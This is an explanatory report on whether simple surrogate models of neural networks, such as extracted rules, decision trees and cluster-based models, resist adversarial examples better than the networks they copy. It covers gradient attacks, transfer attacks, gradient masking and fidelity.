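# Are simple surrogates of neural networks harder to fool than the networks they copy?

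## Surrogates, fidelity and adversarial examples

A deep neural network that classifies images takes in a grid of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given image got a given answer. So people build simpler models, called surrogates, that imitate the original network. A surrogate may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, an automaton (a machine that steps between a fixed set of states) or a smaller network.

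An attacker can often make a deep network give a wrong answer with high confidence by making a carefully chosen change to an image that is too small for a person to notice. An input altered like this is called an adversarial example. Some surrogates correctly classify adversarial examples that fooled the original network. This does not by itself show that the surrogates are harder to fool, and the reason lies in how attackers make the examples.

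### How a gradient attack works

Robustness tests limit how much an attacker may change an input, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out the usual limit, which requires the altered input to lie within a distance ε of the original. This ε is the perturbation budget. If the distance is the maximum norm, ℓ∞, every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. The inputs within the budget form the perturbation ball around the original input. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It can overstate the model's robustness, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that this one missed.

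Random noise makes a poor attack. A good one borrows the machinery of training. Training uses a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with parameters θ does worse on input x with true label y, and it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and moves the pixels in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, boiled this down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

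x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero entry moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, this was enough to make the image classifier GoogLeNet label a panda a "gibbon", in a picture that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call famous in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

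Such small changes can suffice because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Changing every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. With 784 pixels (the size of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset), an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score rises by 9.8. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because it pushes the score up about as often as down.

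Simplicity alone does not protect a classifier from adversarial examples. For a two-class linear model, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, with the same budget, the error rate under attack was 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

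Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

If the slope changes along the way, an attacker does better to take small steps and recompute the slope after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this by repeating FGSM with a small step size and clipping the result back into the ball each time. For a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, they took ten steps of one level each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point in the ball and made the method their standard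 test, calling it projected gradient descent (PGD). They tried it on a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, after adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. The network correctly classified 56.1% of the test images under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD.

### What a surrogate is for

Surrogates come from a separate line of research that doesn't involve an attacker. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, review 89 papers, the earliest from 1988, that aim to restate a network as rules people can read. Other researchers want a model that uses less memory and energy or runs faster. Both groups care about fidelity, which is the share of inputs, from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the original network give the same answer. Accuracy compares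 answers with the true labels instead. A perfectly faithful surrogate therefore repeats every mistake of the original. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, also found high-fidelity surrogates for regression networks that predicted worse than plain linear models trained directly on the data.

Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, for example, built a surrogate for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At each of four layers, they compressed each training image's activations (the layer's intermediate results) to 20 numbers and used those numbers to sort the images into 15 clusters. To classify a new image, the surrogate finds the image's cluster at each layer, looks up how often each class occurred among the training images in that cluster, and averages these frequencies over the four layers.

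That drastic reduction lowers accuracy surprisingly little, from the network's 0.869 on test images to the surrogate's 0.845. The surrogate's fidelity is 0.923, though it falls to 0.61 on a harder task with 20 classes. Liu and Arık wanted to explain the network by showing people similar training images. This raised users' trust to 3.67 on a five-point scale, against 2.59 with random training images. They ran no adversarial test.

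Suppose somebody did run one. "Is the surrogate harder to fool?" could then mean any of these:

- **Transferred examples.** Does the surrogate correctly classify adversarial examples that an attacker crafted on the original network? Giving one model examples made for another is a transfer attack.
- **Direct attack.** Does the surrogate hold up when the attacker crafts examples against the surrogate itself?
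- **Inheritance.** If the original network was already robust, for instance through adversarial training, does the surrogate take that over?

The answers can differ widely, even for a model that is not a surrogate. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. It did almost as well, at 86.0%, on PGD examples that they had crafted on an ordinarily trained copy of it, but under direct attack its accuracy was only the 45.8% given above. A tester who had run only the transfer attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about forty points. Carlini and colleagues call evaluations with attacks not adapted to the model "of very limited utility", and testing a surrogate on adversarial examples made for the original network is one such evaluation.

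### When a surrogate must inherit

How close does a surrogate have to be before it shares the original's strengths and weaknesses? There is a short calculation for this.

Write f_k(z) for the original network's score for class k at input z, and g_k(z) for the surrogate's. Suppose that everywhere in the perturbation ball around x, and for every class, the two scores differ by at most δ. At some z in the ball the original chooses class c. Its margin m(z) is the gap between its score for c and its score for the runner-up. Then for any other class k:

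g_c(z) − g_k(z) ≥ (f_c(z) − δ) − (f_k(z) + δ) ≥ m(z) − 2δ

If the surrogate's score for every class is within δ of the original network's, then at worst it scores the original's top class δ too low and the runner-up δ too high. The surrogate therefore gives the same answer wherever the original's margin, the gap between its top two scores, exceeds 2δ.

If the original is right throughout the ball with a margin above 2δ, no attack within the budget can fool the surrogate at x. If the original is wrong at some point in the ball with a margin above 2δ, that point also fools the surrogate. A close copy can therefore do better than its original only on adversarial examples that the original gets wrong by a margin of 2δ or less.

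FGSM examples often go well past that line. The deeper network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked made its mistakes with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a mistake at that level, the other classes share the remaining 2.4%, so the margin is at least 0.952. A surrogate that predicts a different class there must differ from the original by at least 0.476 in some class's probability, so it is not a close copy at that image, even if it is one on ordinary images.

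### Why fidelity on test data does not settle it

The condition must hold at every point in the ball, but fidelity on a test set measures only whether the final answers match at the centre. The condition can therefore fail at many other points in the ball even when fidelity is high.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two input variables that are perfectly correlated in the data. The original model answers "yes" if x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate answers "yes" if x₁ ≥ 0. Since the two variables always agree, fidelity is 100%. Suppose the input is (0.1, 0.1) and the attacker has a budget of 0.2. An attacker working on the original lowers x₂ to −0.1, which flips the original's answer but not the surrogate's, so the surrogate passes the transfer test. An attacker working on the surrogate can flip its answer just as easily by lowering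 x₁ instead.

If x₂ is instead always ten times x₁, the same input becomes (0.1, 1). No perturbation within the budget can then fool the original, but one can still fool the surrogate. The surrogate matched the original perfectly on the data throughout, yet it avoided the original's weakness in one case and lost the original's robustness in the other.

There is also some evidence that surrogates are least faithful near the decision boundary, the region adversarial examples have to enter. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network on a two-dimensional toy problem, picked 50 points where it was almost exactly undecided between the classes, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.1094 close to those points and 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood. That ratio may not hold for image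 networks, but errors in a small region near the boundary generally have little effect on an overall fidelity score, because the score is an average.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a stricter criterion for surrogates. For each input, they take the surrogate's worst disagreement with the original over all allowed perturbations, and they choose the surrogate for which this worst disagreement is smallest on average. This is much closer to the 2δ condition, but because it is an average over inputs, the surrogate can still disagree badly with the original near some of them.

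The extreme case is a pruning method by Emine and colleagues, described in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). It shrinks an ensemble of decision trees while requiring the smaller model to favour the original's answer by a fixed margin at every possible input. The algorithm searches for inputs where the two models disagree, adds each as a new constraint, and stops when none are left. The result is the same classifier as the original, so it has exactly the same robust accuracy for any attack budget. Newer variants in the same survey compress further by guaranteeing agreement only on plausible inputs, or only where the original is confident. An adversarial example may well fall outside such a region, where the smaller model is no longer guaranteed to match the original.

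### Being right where the original is wrong

When an adversarial example fools the original network, the network's answer is wrong, so a surrogate that answers correctly must disagree with it. **On a set of such examples, every correct answer from the surrogate is therefore a failure to imitate the original**, and the surrogate's accuracy can be at most one minus its fidelity on the set. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) reports that its rules correctly classified 376 of 1,000 images that had all fooled the network, so the rules' fidelity on those images cannot be above 62.4%.

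This makes the original's score of zero on such a set an odd baseline. Any model that departs from the original will beat it, and with two classes, random guessing would get about half of the examples right.

A surrogate can also be right where its network is wrong without any attack. Liu and Arık's network is wrong on 13.1% of ordinary test images. Their surrogate disagrees with it on 7.7% and is 2.42 percentage points less accurate overall. The surrogate could therefore be right where the network is wrong on up to 2.64% of the images, a fifth of the network's errors. That would happen because two imperfect models make somewhat different mistakes, not because the surrogate is robust.

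Kurakin and colleagues use a similar measure. They printed adversarial images, photographed the prints, and measured the share that the network no longer misclassified, which they called the destruction rate. Anything that disrupts the attacker's pattern can raise this rate. A surrogate's score on adversarial examples made for the original network could also be a destruction rate.

### The explanations, and a trap in testing them

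Two proposed mechanisms would give the surrogate real robustness. The first is lost information, where the surrogate discards the fine detail that the perturbation relied on. The second is discretisation, where the surrogate replaces continuous values with a few levels, so a small change usually leaves a value on the same level.

The rival explanation is that an attack designed for one model is weaker against any other, especially when the two models' gradients point in different directions. Such an attack can still work, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes adversarial examples that fool models of quite different kinds.

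Only a direct attack on a surrogate can show whether it is robust or merely different from the network it copies, but gradient-based attacks can fail on some surrogates. The output of a rule set or a decision tree changes in jumps and is flat between them, so the gradient there is zero. FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so it returns the clean image unchanged. The measured robust accuracy then equals the clean accuracy, which makes the model seem invulnerable.

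This is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients mislead or stall the attack, although adversarial examples exist nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term for models without useful gradients and describes an easy way to attack them. The attacker trains their own smooth model on the target's outputs, crafts adversarial examples against it, and uses them on the target. The attack literature often calls this model a surrogate too, but this report calls it the attacker's substitute.

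Many specialists have mistaken masked gradients for robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one in part. They also list warning signs, including an attack that works better with one step than with many, transferred examples that do more damage than a direct attack, and an attack that still fails on some images when there is no limit on how much it can change them.

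Liu and Arık's surrogate would need these checks as well. An attacker could run PGD on it, because gradients can be computed from its output back to the pixels. But Liu and Arık designed the cluster assignments to be sparse, so the gradient may be close to zero for an image that sits firmly inside one cluster. If PGD failed on such an image, the tester would still have to find out whether the surrogate was robust or the gradient was too small to guide the attack.

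## Rules extracted from an image classifier

Odense and d'Avila Garcez briefly tested a surrogate on adversarial examples at the end of a paper on how much of a deep network people can restate as readable rules. They worked with convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small filters across the image. Their network for MNIST has two such layers, then a layer of 128 units, then an output layer with one unit per digit. Rules for the inner layers were mostly inaccurate or too long to read, but rules for the output layer were short and accurate. The surrogate they tested therefore keeps the network through the 128-unit layer and replaces only the output layer with rules.

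### How the extraction works

Each rule is an M-of-N rule, which is true when at least M of its N conditions hold. Each condition, called a literal, is a statement about one unit that is either true or false. For example, the rule 2-of-{X₁, X₂, not X₃} is true when at least two of its three literals are true.

A unit's activation is a continuous number, so the algorithm turns it into a true-or-false literal by choosing a split value. The literal is true if the activation is above the split. For an output unit, the algorithm picks the split with the highest information gain, meaning the one that leaves the network's own predicted labels least mixed on each side. It then picks a split for each of the 128 hidden units, this time to separate the cases where the output literal is true from those where it is false. Every output unit gets its own set of 128 splits, so the same hidden activation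 can make a literal true in the rule for 3 and false in the rule for 8.

The algorithm then searches for the best rule. If a hidden unit has a negative weight to the output unit, the algorithm negates its literal. It sorts the literals by the size of their weights and considers only rules built from the first N of them. With 128 inputs, that leaves 8,256 rules, plus one that is always true and one that is always false. A search over every subset of literals would cover about 2 × 10⁴⁰ rules. In the doctoral thesis behind the paper, *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) proves that this shortcut finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are binary and all combinations of them count equally. But real hidden units tend to be correlated, so a unit with a large weight may add little to the literals already in the rule, and the search can miss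 the best rule.

The algorithm returns the rule R with the lowest loss:

L(R) = E(R) + βC(R)

E is the share of sample inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. C measures the rule's length when it is written out as a plain list of alternatives. A 2-of-3 rule becomes three pairs, or six literals, and an M-of-N rule has M literals for each way of choosing M from N. C is the logarithm of that length divided by the logarithm of the greatest length possible with the available inputs. The constant β sets how much extra error the algorithm accepts for a shorter rule.

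Odense gives the example of a first-layer unit that reads a 25-pixel patch in a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The search returns four different rules as β rises. When β is zero, it returns a 3-of-6 rule with an error of 6.1% and a complexity of 0.227. It switches to a 2-of-4 rule (7.7% and 0.138) at a β of about 0.18, and to a 2-of-3 rule (10.0% and 0.099) at about 0.59. Above 2.3, it returns a single literal, with an error of 33% and a complexity of zero.

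### 376 images out of 1,000

Odense and d'Avila Garcez used FGSM on the MNIST network to make the 1,000 images mentioned earlier. The network misclassified all of them, while the rules classified 376 correctly. On ordinary images, rules extracted from the same layer with β = 0 agreed with the network 99.6% of the time. Together, these results can give the impression that a near-perfect copy correctly classified over a third of the images that fooled the network.

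But the 99.6% is agreement on each output unit, averaged over the units, whereas fidelity as defined earlier is agreement on the predicted class. If the network answers 8 and the rules answer 3, they still agree on the units for the other eight digits, so their agreement on that image is 80%. If each unit is on only for its own digit, a rule that always answered "off" would agree with its unit on about 90% of images. An average error of 0.4% per unit means four wrong unit answers per hundred images, so up to 4% of images could have at least one wrong rule.

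Some later papers on rule extraction report the stricter measure. In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) extracted rules from a network that sorts faces into male and female, splitting each filter's activations at their average. The rules chose the same class as the network 91.1% of the time.

It is also doubtful that the 99.6% belongs to the rules that faced the adversarial examples. The rules with 99.6% agreement had an average complexity of 0.7. In the thesis, which reports the adversarial test in more detail, the rules that got 376 images right had an average complexity of only 0.165. The thesis also gives results for simpler rules on 1,000 adversarial examples:

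| Average complexity of the rules | Adversarial examples classified correctly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.165 | 376 |
| 0.056 | 331 |
| 0.044 | 317 |
| 0.017 | 313 |
| 0.004 | 192 |

The simplest rules did worst, although Odense had expected them to be the hardest to fool. Odense reasoned that an attack pushes many unimportant units at once, and a short rule ignores most of them. This is a version of the lost-information explanation. Odense doesn't report the share of ordinary images that each set of rules gets right, so the simplest rules may just be worse classifiers. Either way, the table doesn't support the lost-information explanation.

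The gain was smaller on a second network, which recognises 40 people in the Olivetti faces dataset. The rules extracted from it agreed with its output units on 100% of the ordinary images, but classified only 12.5% of 400 FGSM examples correctly. They classified 18% correctly of 400 examples from L-BFGS, an attack that uses an optimiser to search for a small change that fools the network. The rules that matched their network more closely on ordinary images therefore also shared more of its mistakes. One would expect this if the rules classify adversarial examples correctly only where they fail to imitate the network, but two networks are too few to establish a pattern.

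### Why thresholds might help, and when they hurt

Rules could still plausibly resist an attack that fools the network. Suppose an attack shifts each of the 128 hidden units by 0.02, always in the harmful direction, and every weight to the output unit has size 0.5. The output score then moves by 128 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.28, which may well be enough to change the network's answer. But if every unit started more than 0.02 away from its split, no literal flips, so every rule gives the same answer as before.

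An M-of-N rule can still hold after some of its literals flip. If k of them are true, the attacker has to flip k − M + 1 of the true ones to turn the rule off. The easiest to flip are those whose units are closest to their splits. If the attacker can shift every unit by the same amount, that amount must exceed the (k − M + 1)th smallest distance between a true literal's unit and its split.

The same calculation shows how thresholds can make a rule easier to fool. Take a 2-of-3 rule with exactly two true literals, whose units lie 0.001 and 0.3 above their splits. An attacker needs to flip only one of them, so lowering the first unit by just over 0.001 turns the rule off. That shift changes the network's score by about 0.0005, which would hardly ever change its decision. A threshold on a unit or a pixel removes the effect of any shift that stays on one side of it, but a tiny shift across it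 has the same effect as a large one.

So a lot depends on how far the units usually are from their splits, and neither the paper nor the thesis gives those distances. The method for choosing splits doesn't guarantee that they are large. Information gain depends only on which examples fall on each side, so a split in a narrow gap between two groups scores as well as a split in a wide one.

*IDSForge* (2026) turns such distances into a guarantee for rules that detect network intrusions. Each rule gives a range for some features of the traffic, and harmless traffic that lies inside those ranges with a margin γ stays inside them under any shift smaller than γ. Those rules apply directly to the input, whereas the MNIST rules apply to hidden units, which can change by more than ε even when no pixel does. The layers in between can combine many small pixel changes into a large shift, as the output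 layer does in the example above.

### What the test leaves open

Odense and d'Avila Garcez call their experiments "preliminary" and conclude only that the rules "may be more robust to certain adversarial attacks". They don't report the perturbation budget or how they chose the 1,000 examples. If they kept only the attacks that succeeded, the network's score of zero was guaranteed.

The thesis makes that likely. Odense generated the examples with the software package Foolbox, at least for the faces network. The package's version of FGSM looks for the smallest step that makes the model misclassify the image, rather than using a fixed ε (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017, *Foolbox*). Odense doesn't mention any other setting.

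If the MNIST examples came from this procedure, they lie just past the network's decision boundary, where its margin is close to zero. By the 2δ argument, even a very close copy can classify such images correctly. A copy whose boundary differed slightly and at random might get about half of them right. The rules' 376 correct answers would then not be evidence of robustness, and a slightly larger step in the same direction might fool the rules too.

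It is also unclear how ten rules yield one class. Each rule tests only for its own digit, so an unusual image may satisfy two rules or none. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies whether a set of rules ever contradicts itself and whether it covers every input. For rules built from linear inequalities, these checks are co-NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases probably doesn't exist. In practice, people adopt a convention. For example, *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) uses a majority vote among the rules and assigns a default class if none applies. A different convention could have raised or lowered the count of 376.

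Odense and d'Avila Garcez also did not test a comparison model, such as a second network trained in the ordinary way, which might have done as well or better. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), for instance, the image network AlexNet kept about 77% accuracy on FGSM examples made for another network, VGG, whose own accuracy fell to about 18%.

The most serious gap is that they report no direct attack on the rules. FGSM alone would fail because the rules' output has no useful gradient, but Foolbox offers ways around this. Rauber and colleagues describe a feature that combines one model's predictions with another's gradients. A tester could use the network's gradient to choose a direction, then enlarge the step until the rules gave a wrong answer. Comparing the size of that step with the size that fooled the network would show how much robustness, if any,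 the rules add in that direction. Foolbox also includes the Boundary Attack, which needs only a model's final answers.

### Later tests

Researchers have since tested related models, but no test described here directly attacks rules extracted from a trained network. *Searching for internal symbols underlying deep learning* (2024) comes closest. It groups the hidden activations of an image network into as many as 1,000 clusters per layer and treats each cluster as a symbol. A table records how often each symbol occurred with each class in the training images. To classify a new image, the method finds the symbols for the region that contains the object and looks up the most likely class. With 78 classes to choose from, symbols from a late layer gave the right class for about 80% of ordinary images.

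The test used AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, to craft examples against the networks with ε = 0.03. The networks' accuracy dropped, but that of the symbol-based predictions hardly changed. This looks much better than 376 out of 1,000, but the procedure used the correct label of each clean image to locate the object, so the correct answer influenced which part of the image the symbols came from. The attack also aimed to change the networks' output, not the symbols. An attacker who knew about the clusters could try to push the activations into a different cluster.

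Newer extraction methods produce more readable programs, but these also depend on what the network detects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which turns the filters in a network's last convolutional layer into a logic program. One rule in such a program might classify an image as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. An attacker could defeat this rule by making the network detect a sink, without hiding the bed.

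Other studies attack neurosymbolic models, which combine a network with logical reasoning from the start. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025), the models had to add up the handwritten digits in several images. With three images, attacks succeeded about three times as often on a plain network as on the neurosymbolic models. This may be because the neurosymbolic models had correct knowledge of addition built in, while the plain network had to learn it from examples. Rules copied from a trained network would lack that built-in knowledge. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) studies attacks that plant a hidden trigger during training and finds that symbolic knowledge improves resistance only under certain conditions.

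## How well adversarial examples transfer between kinds of model

The MNIST rules' score of 376 out of 1,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how an unrelated model would do on images made to fool the network. In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow measured something close to this in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They trained several kinds of classifier on the same digits, made adversarial examples for each, and tested all the others on them.

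### Five kinds of classifier and a vote

The models were trained on 50,000 MNIST digits with their true labels, so none was a surrogate of another. One was a deep convolutional network. Two were linear: logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between classes as far as it can from the nearest training images. The fourth was a decision tree, which tests in sequence whether single pixels are brighter than some threshold. The fifth was a nearest-neighbour model, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. The sixth, an ensemble, returned the most common prediction of the other five.

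To attack the deep network, Papernot and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. The models misclassified these shares of the resulting images:

| Model that received the images | Share misclassified |
|---|---|
| Deep network (direct attack) | 38.27% |
| Logistic regression | 23.02% |
| SVM | 64.32% |
| Decision tree | 79.31% |
| Nearest neighbour | 8.36% |
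| Ensemble | 20.72% |

The decision tree misclassified twice as many of these images as the network they were made to fool. Across all the attacks, the tree was the most vulnerable model, with misclassification rates of up to 89.29%, and the deep network was the least, with rates of 0.82% to 38.27%. If simplicity protected a classifier, the tree should have been less vulnerable than the network.

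The comparison isn't quite fair to the tree, because the 0.82% came from examples made for the tree, and that attack changes only the few pixels that lead to a nearby branch with a different answer. It changed images by 1.05% on average, against 11.5% for the attacks on the network and the linear models. But the table uses the same images for every model, and the tree and the SVM still did worst.

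These figures also give a rough baseline for surrogates. The network misclassified 38.27% of the images and logistic regression misclassified 23.02%. At most 60.2% of the images that fooled the network could therefore have fooled logistic regression too, so it must have got at least 39.8% of them right. The same calculation gives at least 78.2% for nearest neighbour. The rules got 37.6% right in their test, but the two sets of images are not directly comparable, because the network misclassified all 1,000 images in that test.

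This comparison is loose, because the networks differed and the perturbation budgets probably did too. Logistic regression has hardly any robustness, even though it got two fifths or more of the deep network's adversarial examples right. When Papernot and colleagues trained five logistic regression models on separate sets of 10,000 digits and attacked each with ε = 0.3, more than 94% of the examples made for one model fooled any other.

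They also ran that test on five deep networks with the same design, each trained on a different set of digits, and tuned the attack until it fooled its target almost every time. At least 49% of the examples made for one network fooled each of the others. In the pair with the weakest transfer, the second network correctly classified about half of the images.

The ranking of models does not hold in every study. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), decision trees and nearest-neighbour models resisted adversarial examples crafted on a deep network better than SVMs and linear models did. Those attacks were targeted, so they counted as successful only if the model gave one particular wrong answer, and a tree that gave a different wrong answer was counted as resisting the attack.

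### The angle between two gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that attacks transfer because different models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one model also fools another. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) expressed this idea as a formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

Let f be the model that the attacker works on and g the model that receives the examples, with losses ℓ_f and ℓ_g. If the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, the best small step against f goes straight along its gradient:

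δ = ε ∇ℓ_f / ‖∇ℓ_f‖

For small changes, g's loss rises by about δ · ∇ℓ_g. Putting in δ gives

ℓ_g(x + δ) − ℓ_g(x) ≈ ε ‖∇ℓ_g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a direct attack f and g are the same model, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖∇ℓ_g‖. **The cosine is therefore the effect of the transferred attack as a fraction of the effect of a direct one.** If it is 0.3, the surrogate feels 30% of what a direct attack would do to it, however robust or fragile it is.

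FGSM instead limits the largest change to any pixel, so the formula weights each pixel by the size of its entry in g's gradient. The ratio is then the share of the weight on pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the share where they have opposite signs. If the signs agree on 60% of the weight and disagree on 40%, the transferred attack has a fifth of the effect of a direct attack.

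Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They trained the attacked models and the receiving models on separate sets of 5,900 images, and each model misclassified 1% to 3% of clean test images. The table gives error rates for perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 1, which is about 0.036 per pixel if every pixel changes equally. All the transferred examples come from one kind of neural network, trained without a penalty on large weights.

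| Model that received the images | Clean | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network of the same kind | 1% | 11% | 31% |
| SVM, weak penalty on large weights | 3% | 20% | 96% |
| SVM, strong penalty on large weights | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| Random forest (30 decision trees) | 2% | 52% | no gradient to use |

A tester who had only the transferred examples would conclude that the first SVM gets 80% of images right under attack, when it actually gets 4% right.

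The cosine between the network's gradient and this SVM's was 0.26, and the ratio of the two error rates was 0.21. For the second network, the cosine was 0.65 and the ratio was 0.35. The cosine and the ratio need not match exactly, because the formula is about the loss, while an error rate counts only the images that cross a boundary. Across all pairs of models with gradients, the correlation between the cosine and this ratio was 0.91.

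The random forest does not fit this account, because it has no gradient and therefore no angle. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that classified an image as an "8" whenever a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Training picks thresholds from values that occur in the data, so for a pixel that is almost always black in one class, the threshold ends up very close to black. The attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so some changes are bound to cross a threshold. On a malware dataset where the attack could alter only a few features, forests were much more robust.

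The tree's 79.31% in the 2016 result may also have little to do with the deep network's gradient, since almost any change to every pixel might have had the same effect.

### Gradient size and the luck of one training run

The angle is one of three factors that Demontis and colleagues use to explain transfer. Another is the size of the receiving model's gradient, ‖∇ℓ_g‖, which limits how much any small attack can raise that model's loss.

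Simplicity does help here. A penalty on large weights makes a model simpler in the sense that its output changes more slowly, and the direct attack fooled the SVM with the strong penalty on 19% of images instead of 96%. The difference was much smaller for transferred examples (10% against 20%). The benefit shrank at larger budgets, with error rates of 79% and 100% at a budget of 2, and 100% for both at 5.

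Comparing gradient sizes shows which model is easier to fool only if the models are of the same type. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten can make its gradient ten times larger without changing any of its answers. In the experiment, the logistic regression model with the weak penalty had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

The remaining factor concerns the model under attack. Suppose somebody retrained it on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If its loss on a given image would come out very different, then the attack may have exploited an accident of one training run, which no other model shares. Demontis and colleagues measure this as the variance of the loss over training sets D:

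V(x, y) = E_D[ℓ_f²] − (E_D[ℓ_f])²

At a budget of 2, adversarial examples made for the SVM with the weak penalty fooled the other models 22% of the time on average, while those made for the SVM with the strong penalty fooled the same models 69% of the time. So even a fragile surrogate can score well on adversarial examples made for the original network if that network is irregular.

### Smoothness, and results up to 2026

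The formula uses the gradient at the starting image, but attacks like PGD take many steps, and the gradient may change direction along the way. Later work therefore also considers smoothness, or how little the gradient changes as the input changes. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measures smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, where a small value means a smooth model.

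They use it in a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers. The bound weakens as the gradients diverge because it includes the term √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients anywhere in the data. This term is the distance between unit vectors along the two gradients, so it is zero if they point the same way and 1.41 if they are at right angles. Rougher models also weaken the bound.

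The two factors can conflict. Adversarial examples made on a network that was adversarially trained with a small budget transfer better than those made on an ordinary network, but with a large budget they transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that more adversarial training keeps making the network smoother but also makes its gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks. They suspect the gradients change because the network is trained on adversarial examples, which are unlike natural images. Four common ways of altering training data, such as cutting out or mixing parts of images, also made gradients less similar and transfer weaker.

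Tests that use transferred examples may overstate how hard a surrogate is to fool. People often train surrogates on altered or artificial inputs, because they can label as many as they like with the original network. If such inputs make the surrogate's gradients less like the original's, the surrogate will score better on transferred examples even when a direct attack works as well as before.

Gradient similarity and smoothness are still the usual explanations for transfer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks models that handle both images and text, lists them first among earlier explanations. Some defences try to exploit them. *DRIFT* (2025) puts different filters in front of one classifier and treats a low squared cosine between their gradients as a sign that attacks won't transfer.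 But squaring discards the sign. A cosine of −0.8 gives a high squared value of 0.64, even though the formula above predicts that the attack would lower the other model's loss.

In recent studies, transfer depends heavily on the models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input remain sensitive to attack in different image classifiers. The overlap was close to zero and transfer was weak, both between two ordinary classifiers and between an ordinary and an adversarially trained one. Among adversarially trained classifiers, the overlap was consistently positive and transfer was stronger, even with plain PGD. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained networks produce examples that transfer better, including between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

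Weak transfer between ordinary classifiers seems at odds with the transfer rates of 49% or more reported in 2016, though the very large perturbation budget on MNIST may explain much of the difference. Whatever the reason, if an unrelated classifier already gets most of a network's adversarial examples right, a surrogate must do better than that to show unusual robustness. A good score would be more surprising if both the original and the surrogate had undergone adversarial training, because such models tend to share their weak spots.

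Outside image classification, transfer can be weaker still. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) attacked networks that stand in for slow simulations of heat and flow in a nuclear reactor, changing one input value at a time. Attacks that had worked on one design still worked on it 83% of the time, but they worked on other designs only 2% to 6% of the time. Attacks made for two of the other designs transferred 9% to 36% of the time.

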